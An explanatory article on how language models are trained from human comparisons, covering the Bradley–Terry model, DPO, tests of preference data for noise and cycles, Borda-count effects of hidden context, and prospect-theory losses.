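# Modelling human biases and preference dispersion when training language models on human preferences

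## How models are trained on human comparisons, and what the Bradley–Terry model assumes

A large language model first learns to predict text. A second round of training, called post-training, then turns it into an assistant, partly by using human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and adjust the model until it tends to write the kind of answer people picked. To do this, they use a statistical model of how people choose, usually the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer to a prompt has one hidden score and that each choice shows, with some random error, which score is higher. But real people feel losses more than equal gains, misjudge probabilities, tire, favour certain formats and disagree with one another, and a body of research now modifies the standard model to account for such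 behaviour.

Human comparisons are one of several training signals in use in 2026. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers reward correctness directly. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert reserves preferences for cases with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Even in those cases, a language model can supply the labels in place of people, but Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this changes the source of the labels, not the training objective.

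### From choices to a reward model

Laboratories publish little about how they collect comparisons, so OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is still useful even though the model is obsolete. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who mostly wrote example answers and ranked answers generated by language models. For each ranking, a contractor ordered between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Two contractors agreed on which answer in a pair was better about 73% of the time.

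Lambert describes collecting preferences on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most teams then keep only which answer won, so training treats "slightly better" and "far better" the same.

The next step is to fit a reward model. Developers take a language model, remove the final layer that outputs words, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Given a prompt x and an answer y, the network returns a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices:

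P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a widening gap pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. Fitting means choosing the network's weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

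averaged over all pairs. If the network scores the chosen answer one point higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores the other way. OpenAI's team found that shuffling all pairs into one pile made the network overfit within a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking overlap so heavily. Keeping all pairs from a prompt together in one batch cured this.

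### Training the policy under a KL penalty

The language model in training is the policy. It gives each possible answer a probability π(y|x). Developers also keep a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference model, with probabilities π₀(y|x). They look for the policy that maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over the answers the policy itself writes. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it equals the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. That log-ratio is the implied reward of an answer, and its unit is the nat. An implied reward of 0 means that training has left the answer's probability alone; 1 nat means that the answer has become about 2.7 times as likely. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat of drift.

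Without the penalty, training would push the policy toward whatever text scored highest, even text unlike anything the labellers compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the text it was fitted on, and an unpenalised policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. InstructGPT's developers trained the policy on the penalised score with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, the training code subtracts a penalty at each token for departing from the reference model, and an update makes answers with a high net score more likely.

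### Bradley–Terry from scores and noise

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the Bradley–Terry formula to Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths" in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who stated it formally in 1952. One derivation, given in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), starts from a labeller who perceives each score with some error.

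Suppose the labeller perceives r(A) + ε(A) for answer A and r(B) + ε(B) for answer B, and picks the answer with the larger value. The two errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right. The chance that such a draw falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)). If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), answer A wins whenever ε(B) is smaller than ε(A) + d.

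Fix ε(A) at some value t for a moment. The chance that A wins is then exp(−e^(−(t+d))). To get the overall chance, average this over all values of t, weighting each by the Gumbel density e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)). Substituting u = e^(−t) reduces the average to a simple integral:

P(A wins) = ∫ exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) du, from 0 to infinity, = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Nothing in psychology singles out Gumbel errors. Normally distributed errors lead to a rival, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, whose curve has almost the same shape. The better argument for Bradley–Terry is that it adds little of its own. Among models that reproduce a given set of average win rates it has the greatest entropy, and Fang and colleagues compare its role to that of the normal distribution elsewhere in statistics.

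### Why one global κ cannot be measured

Let answer A have a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and out of 1,000 comparisons labellers should choose A about 731 times. (This 73% is not the agreement rate of InstructGPT's contractors. Two people who each choose A with probability 0.73, independently, agree only 61% of the time.)

Some labellers are more careful than others. The rationality parameter κ expresses this by multiplying the gap:

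P(A preferred to B) = σ(κ · (r(A) − r(B)))

At κ = 0 the labeller chooses at random, and at a very large κ the labeller almost always chooses the answer with the higher score. If the labeller's errors are modelled as Gumbel noise, κ is one divided by the scale of that noise. Doubling κ from 1 to 2 and halving the scores from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0.5 keeps κ times the score gap at 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the prediction is still 73%. The same rescaling preserves the prediction for every pair in the dataset, so no number of comparisons can distinguish consistent labellers judging answers with close scores from inconsistent labellers judging answers with scores far apart.

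The noise scale has to be fixed by convention, and the standard choice is to set it to one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this explicitly when it derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead defines the reward as a weighted mix of several components and requires the weights to sum to one. This also determines the noise level, provided the compared answers differ from one another in enough ways. The resulting noise level describes labellers relative to that constraint, and a different constraint would give a different number.

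A method that adds only a single global κ therefore offers nothing new. The KL-penalised policy depends on the scores only through r/β, so changing β can reproduce any effect that κ has on the policy.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a κ that varies because labellers pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. The paper proves that uneven attention can change the order of the rewards, whereas uniform attention only rescales them. In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers can easily see the difference between B and C, but find the differences involving A hard to see. In one version of the example, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. The majority is right in every comparison, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because B's large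 margin over C raises its score. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not correct the order and would make the fit more confident in it.

### Deriving DPO

Reinforcement learning is costly and temperamental, and for this particular objective it turns out to be avoidable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rests on the fact that the best policy has a formula. For one prompt, the objective is the policy's average of

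r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. The score can then move inside the logarithm, which leaves the average of

log( π(y|x) / [π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible answers, and let q(y|x) be the bracket divided by Z(x). The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x). The second term does not involve the policy at all. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals q. The best policy is therefore

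q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by the exponential of the score over β, and rescale.

This is useless as a recipe, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β · log(q(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

so the score of an answer is β times its implied reward, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, and in the difference the awkward term cancels. Substituting into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of q, yields the DPO loss:

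loss = −log σ( β · [implied reward of chosen − implied reward of rejected] )

The loss can be computed from the two models' probabilities for two known texts, so training requires no separate reward model and no sampling of answers. (Rafailov and colleagues include β in their "implicit reward"; the implied reward above leaves it out.) The updates raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way. A simpler loss without this weighting produced summaries that mostly repeated the word "when".

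In the earlier example, A and B have scores of 2 and 1, so the best policy raises the log-odds of A over B by 1/β nats relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the trained policy splits 73 to 27 in favour of A at β = 1, which matches the labellers' own split, and 88 to 12 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the odds exceed 20,000 to 1. A policy in this range nearly always writes the majority's favourite instead of reproducing the mix of human opinion. A global κ would multiply β inside the loss, so DPO cannot separate the two either.

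In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It is also the natural baseline for the methods that add human biases. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO's KL limit holds only at the exact optimum and is not enforced during training, which helps explain why DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

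### What the standard model takes for granted

Training with a reward model and training with DPO rely on the same assumptions about the labeller. There are at least five, and researchers have reported violations of several of them in real preference data.

- One score serves everybody. When developers pool the labels of 40 contractors, the fitted score is a compromise between them, and Rawat stresses that the sampling scheme and the loss decide the terms of that compromise. A single score also ties comparisons together. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. They can never, on balance, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
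- The noise is the same on every prompt and for every labeller. This is the constant κ, and Xing's reversed ranking is what can go wrong without it.
- There is no reference point. Scores of 102 and 101 predict exactly what 2 and 1 predict, so it makes no difference whether both answers delight the labeller or both disappoint. Levels are not even comparable between prompts. In a toy problem about replacing an engine, with two states of wear standing in for two prompts, Rawat recovers rewards from the best policy and finds them 0.76 too low in one state and 0.10 too high in the other, while the differences within each state come out exactly right.
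- Gains and losses count equally. An answer one point better than its rival and an answer one point worse shift the log-odds by the same amount in opposite directions.
- Errors are random. The noise favours neither answer, so on average a labeller's mistakes cancel.

The last assumption is the hardest to check because the model can fit well even when the assumption is false. Suppose labellers consistently favour concise answers or familiar formats, which adds b points to an answer that has the favoured trait. Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry model can then fit the choices perfectly, with a fitted score of κ times the true score plus b. The bias becomes part of the reward, so training on that reward will also push the policy towards the favoured trait. A good fit is evidence that some single score explains the choices, but not that the score measures what anyone wanted.

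### Removing a bias or building one in

There are two quite different reasons to put human psychology into this machinery, and the literature often runs them together.

The first is to remove a labeller's bias, which is treated as measurement error. The researcher models how labellers depart from their considered judgement in order to infer that judgement, which Xing calls the deliberative reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), an example from outside language models, fitted a separate κ to each type of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons, instead of assuming a default. When several types of feedback inform one reward, the ratios between the κs affect the result, unlike a single global κ. In simulations and a user study, the fitted values improved reward learning, even when people's errors were systematic. Overestimating people's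 rationality seriously harmed reward learning.

The second is to build a human bias into the training objective because training then works better. For example, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) borrows the shape of its loss from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. This approach doesn't require evidence that the labellers behaved that way. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that within a broad family of preference-training methods, any valid choice of loss and reward function is compatible with any of the models of human choice they consider. If that is right, we can't infer how people choose from the fact that a loss trains good models, or work out which loss to use from an accurate theory of how people choose.

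Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss λ times as heavily as an equal gain. A researcher with the first aim who finds λ = 2 in the labellers will want to divide it out, so that the policy does not put too much weight on avoiding bad answers. A researcher with the second aim may put λ = 2 into the training loss even if no labeller showed this asymmetry, and keep it if the trained model improves. The two researchers need different evidence. The first has to show that the corrected scores are closer to a judgement the labellers would stand by, which requires an independent way of finding out what that judgement is. The second only has to show that the model is better than one trained with DPO on the same data, with β tuned equally carefully.

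## Testing whether preference data fit the Bradley–Terry model

A researcher needs to know where the Bradley–Terry model fails before adding a human bias to it or removing one. Data with one label per pair are nearly useless for this, because a single choice of A over B is compatible with any score gap. Five checks give better evidence, and each needs some extra labels or an extra option on the labelling form.

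| Check | What to expect if Bradley–Terry holds | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same labeller the same question again | Labellers contradict themselves as often as the fitted probabilities imply | More contradictions: guessing, or answers that depend on wording. Fewer: settled differences between people |
| Ask several labellers about each pair | Votes split only where scores are close | Differences in taste, or an unclear prompt |
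| Compare A with B, B with C and A with C | The best answer beats the worst by the widest margin | Noise that varies between pairs or, if C beats A, no single ranking |
| Let labellers record a tie | Evenly split pairs draw many ties | Strong opposed opinions, which a forced choice makes look like indifference |
| Compare predicted with observed agreement | The two match at every level of confidence | An overconfident reward model, or scores that do not add up across pairs |

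### Repeating a question to the same labeller

Labellers can contradict themselves and still fit the Bradley–Terry model. If a labeller chooses A over B with probability 0.73 each time, independently, two of that labeller's answers will match only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Suppose instead that 73% of labellers always choose A and 27% always choose B. The pooled votes still split 73 to 27, and two different labellers still agree 61% of the time, but no labeller contradicts themselves. Bradley–Terry fits the pooled votes equally well in both cases. Finding out whether the 27% is error or a minority's settled opinion requires asking the same labellers the same question more than once.

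In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated items in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) People in these datasets gave ratings from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between answers, so the results apply to paired choices only by analogy. In PRISM, one person rated two near-identical exchanges in 683 cases, and the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them (20%). The paper also reports a median of 56% per annotator, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled rate of 20%; the pooled rate is the safer figure. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was. For prompts that were paraphrases of each other, 17% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

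The team then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave conflicting ratings to identical exchanges. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real opinion. One annotator, for example, rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four cases looked like carelessness, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These labels rest on the researchers' reading of the content. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend dropping or down-weighting ratings that reflect no real opinion, and redesigning the question where its wording drives the answer.

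Such errors did not cancel out in PluriHarms. The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be mechanical, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. PluriHarms leaves open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

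Repeating comparisons won't identify a labeller who consistently misreads the instructions. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", when the developer meant "informative", will still pass consistency checks.

### Collecting several labels per pair

Two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, were originally released with only a combined verdict on each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) analysed the individual labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, labellers disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one labeller who strongly preferred it. The original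 release of HelpSteer2 omitted the pairs with high disagreement, so testing Bradley–Terry on that release would have overstated how well the model fits.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. A pair could have several causes. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. But someone who prefers a short answer once may not do so again, and disagreement between people can't show whether they would. Ghafouri and colleagues raised this doubt two years later.

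Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a standard reward model gives two responses closer scores when people disagree about which is better. They trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how well a small gap between the scores identified disputed pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice gave 0.44 and 0.49. The formula doesn't cause this failure, since Bradley–Terry can return exactly 60% for one pair that splits 60 to 40. The network had failed to learn which pairs divide people. Later methods, including one in the same paper, estimate a spread of reward alongside the score.

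A language model used as a judge was no better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones. It declared a winner in 74% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and in 73% of the pairs on which people agreed, so a developer who replaces a panel of people with one such judge cannot tell where people disagree.

### Looking for cycles

A cycle appears when labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A few cycles can arise by chance, because some majorities will be wrong when each pair gets only a handful of noisy votes. A stricter test, called strong stochastic transitivity, uses win rates. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A should beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. Any model that gives each answer one score and draws errors independently from the same distribution satisfies this condition, whatever that distribution is.

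Data can fail the condition without containing a cycle. In Xing's example of uneven attention, B beats C 88% of the time, so the condition requires A to beat C at least 88% of the time, but A does so only 60% of the time. A single ranking still matches the majority preference on every pair, but we have to drop the assumption that the noise is the same on every pair.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ran this test on seven open-weight language models. The results are relevant wherever such models supply the preference labels. Each model compared every pair within four sets: 50 jokes, 50 cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 people, where a runaway car must hit one of the pair. The team varied the wording and the order of the options. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the win rates fell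 further short of strong transitivity than sampling noise around a single ranking would explain, and the violations remained when the team held wording and order fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If three labellers each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations give a cycle, or 1 in 18. Cycles become more likely with more answers. For random rankings of n answers, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning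 LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound of 1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋ on the chance of at least one cycle, where ⌊n/3⌋ is n/3 rounded down. For 30 answers the bound is 44%. This is a reason to check preference data for cycles, but it doesn't estimate how many there are, because real opinions are far from random.

There is less evidence from humans. People who use LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a public website, vote between answers from two language models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that these votes break the stronger transitivity conditions, yet GPT-4 still beats every other model in the selected set. Chawla and colleagues estimate that human votes on the runaway-car dilemmas reflect about 2.6 different rankings. Neither dataset contains repeated comparisons of several answers to one prompt, which is the case that matters most for training.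 If pooled votes from such comparisons contain a cycle, the next step is to repeat the questions to individual labellers and see whether each person's votes cycle too.

### Recording ties and checking predicted agreement

Annotators may split 50 to 50 on a pair of responses because they are indifferent or because they have strong preferences that conflict. Bradley–Terry gives the pair a score gap of zero in both cases. Adding a tie option to the annotation form is an easy way to tell them apart.

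The Bradley–Terry model that Zhang and colleagues trained on majority labels was overconfident on MultiPref pairs that most labellers called a tie. It gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 66%, against 79% on pairs where labellers agreed on a winner. The lowest possible figure is 50%, because it always refers to the higher-scored answer, but 66% is still a definite preference where most labellers had none. Training on all the labels lowered the average for ties to 58%.

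The final check is to hold out some pairs with several labels each, group them by the model's predicted probability, and compare each group's prediction with its votes. Among pairs where the model predicts 90%, about 90% of the votes should go to the favoured answer. Agreement rates provide a rougher check. If every labeller picks the more popular answer with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to a p of about 0.84 if all pairs were equally hard. A reward model that predicted 95% on most of those pairs would be overconfident.

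Bradley–Terry also predicts how often A should beat C from the win rates of A over B and B over C. Collecting new labels that compare A with C tests this prediction directly.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Developers may know that their labellers differ and fit Bradley–Terry anyway. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. They prove that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers in the set.

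The reason is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in A's score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

sum over b of σ(r(A) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(A preferred to b)

where b runs over the other answers. In words, A's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so the answer with the higher observed average must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, a free choice of scores, and labellers who see every pair equally often.

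This explains the reversed ranking in Xing's example. Answer A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Answer B wins 40% of the time against A and 88% against C, so it ranks first with an average of 64%. Without C in the comparisons, A ranks first.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10 units. The fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour, but B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the best policy at β = 0.1 chooses A about 98% of the time.

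If the 40% had preferred B by only 0.1 units, the labels would have been identical, but A would have been better on average. No method can distinguish these situations using only people's choices, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in general. The fitted order does match average utility when the hidden differences behave like independent errors with the same distribution for every answer.

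They illustrate this with an assistant for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. Maximising average utility would protect that minority, but it would also give more influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences. The researchers note that this could be dangerous, so the Borda count is not always the worse rule.

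The researchers also measured the effect on real data, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the mixture isn't given the instruction behind each label. The researchers tested three reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, the one trained only on helpfulness labels 52%, and the one trained on the mixture 25%. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so dropping half of the data doesn't solve the problem.

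### Scores are not outcome probabilities

An answer can win many comparisons and still be unlikely to be true. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small language model that predicts what happens when a simulated robot pushes a cube. The model assigned probabilities to 12 possible outcomes, such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. Initially, its estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. The team then trained it further using a truthful judge, who saw two candidate outcomes and chose the one closer to what had happened.

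Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in simulations of the push being described. If the cube lands on its target, the judge prefers a description in which it stops elsewhere on the table to one in which it falls off, even if this push never leaves the cube elsewhere on the table. Because the false description wins such comparisons, the trained model gives it a positive probability. More data did not help, because the distortion is present at the optimum of the loss, which the team had computed before training. Training on the same comparisons with a different loss, which used knowledge of the judge's rule, left at most 1.4 points on such outcomes.

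With the original safety threshold, the distorted model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, compared with 1.7% before. Resetting the threshold fixed most of the problem, but it required the true outcome frequencies that the comparisons were supposed to replace. When the team excluded physically impossible outcomes, about 29 percentage points of probability were still misplaced, but the average loss from bad decisions became small. These results come from one simulated task and one model of 1.5 billion parameters, without the reference model that DPO normally uses. In the same experiments, the Borda result depended heavily on uniform sampling. When the team drew most candidates from the model's own predictions, the optimal order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

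### Near-unanimous pairs

Bradley–Terry predictions become very sensitive to small changes in preference probabilities when labellers almost all agree. Under the model, the odds of A over B equal the odds of A over C multiplied by the odds of C over B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which C beats B only 2% of the time. If A beats C 98.01% of the time, the model predicts that A beats B about 50% of the time. If A beats C 99.99% of the time, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) An increase of about two percentage points in one probability therefore raises the predicted probability that A beats B by almost fifty. Even 100 labels comparing A and C would leave a standard error of about one point, so a realistic dataset would not determine the prediction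 precisely.

They then tested DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of examples, they varied how often the second beat a third, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data, though some swings fell outside the region where the theory predicts them. When a prediction about a third pair depends on two lopsided pairs, it is safer to collect labels for the third pair directly.

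### What choices cannot reveal

Even if the model passes these checks, some questions stay open, including how widely labellers' preferences spread around a shared ranking (their dispersion). As with a global κ, the choices determine only the ratio of the score gap to the noise. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, the gap and the noise could both be small, or both ten times as large. The same holds in Siththaranjan and colleagues' formula for normally distributed scores, where the choice probability depends only on the gap divided by the combined spread. Collecting more labels per pair gives a better estimate of the 60%, which a single label cannot establish, but it does not separate the gap from the noise.

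The same is true of the gaps and the noise on a single prompt, so a method that estimates dispersion prompt by prompt needs another source of information. Asking labellers the same question more than once helps separate each labeller's inconsistency from differences between labellers. Ratings of how much better one answer is than another can also help, if labellers use the scale similarly.

The other limit is that choices alone cannot separate a person's values from their biases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, plus a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains every bias. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. So a labeller who keeps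 choosing the longer answer may like detail and choose well, like brevity and choose badly, or want nothing in particular and follow a habit.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this doesn't help. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an account that is about as simple and says the person wants the exact opposite. An account in which the person wants nothing is simpler than any realistic description of human psychology. (The argument relies on a reasonable choice of language in which to measure simplicity.)

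The theorem applies when any planner is possible. Practical methods avoid its conclusion by allowing only a few planners, such as random error around the true score. That restriction is an assumption about people, and their choices alone cannot justify it. Removing a bias from labels therefore requires a standard from outside the data, for instance that a judgment made after checking the facts counts for more than a first impression.

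### Modelling cyclic preferences

If the checks do turn up real cycles, two common repairs will not help. Curvature passes each score through an increasing function v that flattens large gains and losses. A per-prompt scale multiplies the gap by a positive number κ(x). Together they give

P(A preferred to B) = σ(κ(x) · [v(r(A)) − v(r(B))])

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B exceeds one half exactly when r(A) > r(B). The model therefore can't produce a cycle in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Adding loss aversion doesn't change this, as long as the model measures both answers in a comparison from the same reference point.

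The general preference model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the smallest version, answer A gets the pair (a₁, a₂), answer B gets (b₁, b₂), and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping the answers flips the sign of the expression, so the two probabilities always sum to one. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the expression becomes a₁ − b₁, which is Bradley–Terry. The model can also represent cycles. For example, if three answers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each beats the next about 70% of the time, and the third beats the first just as often. Longer lists add more such circles, and with enough of them the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.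 A network that reads both answers together can represent cycles too, but it needs a separate run for every pair, and its prediction can change with the order of the answers.

The researchers built four artificial datasets of cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They did this by mixing criteria such as honesty and helpfulness from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers. The general preference model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. Bradley–Terry could not have exceeded 67%, because it gives answers a fixed ranking, which can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. The result confirms that the general preference model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences contain them.

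On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, replacing Bradley–Terry with the new model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Policies trained with the new model won more comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, but they also wrote longer answers. After a correction for length, policies trained with Bradley–Terry did better in every second-round and third-round comparison.

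A mixture of ordinary rankings is another option, and is more natural if the cycle comes from groups of people who are each consistent. Chawla and colleagues fitted such a mixture to language models, and it often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. But in 8 of their 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, even though the transitivity test had found violations that one ranking could not explain.

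## Building a value function into the training objective

The Bradley–Terry model has no reference point and counts gains and losses equally. Prospect theory measures gains and losses from a reference point and gives losses more weight, and its formula for perceived value is short enough to write into a training objective. The methods below use all or part of that formula and are intended to train better models. None of them starts by measuring a bias in labellers in order to remove it.

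### The value function in prospect theory

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, which for money is usually what they already have. If z is that distance, its perceived value is

v(z) = z^α for a gain (z ≥ 0)

v(z) = −λ · (−z)^α for a loss (z < 0)

The value function flattens as gains or losses grow if α is below 1, and it weighs a loss more than an equal gain if λ is above 1. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated both parameters from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25.

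Take a coin toss that wins or loses $100. The gain is worth 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The loss is worth −2.25 times that, or about −129.5. The average is −36, so a person with these parameters refuses the gamble, even though on average it costs nothing. (This counts each side of the coin at its true probability of one half. Prospect theory also distorts probabilities, which is a separate subject.)

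Loss aversion explains that refusal, but the curvature of the value function also affects choices. A sure $50 is worth 31.3 and an even chance of $100 is worth 28.8, so the person takes the sure money. With losses, the person prefers to gamble, because a sure loss of $50 is worth −70.4 and an even chance of losing $100 is worth −64.7.

The students' choices also give direct evidence of a reference point. When Tversky and Kahneman increased the possible loss in a 50-50 gamble by $30, the median student wanted the possible gain increased by $62 to compensate. They then added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose money, and the median student wanted only $29 to compensate for the same $30 reduction. A theory based only on final amounts has trouble explaining why such a small shift matters so much.

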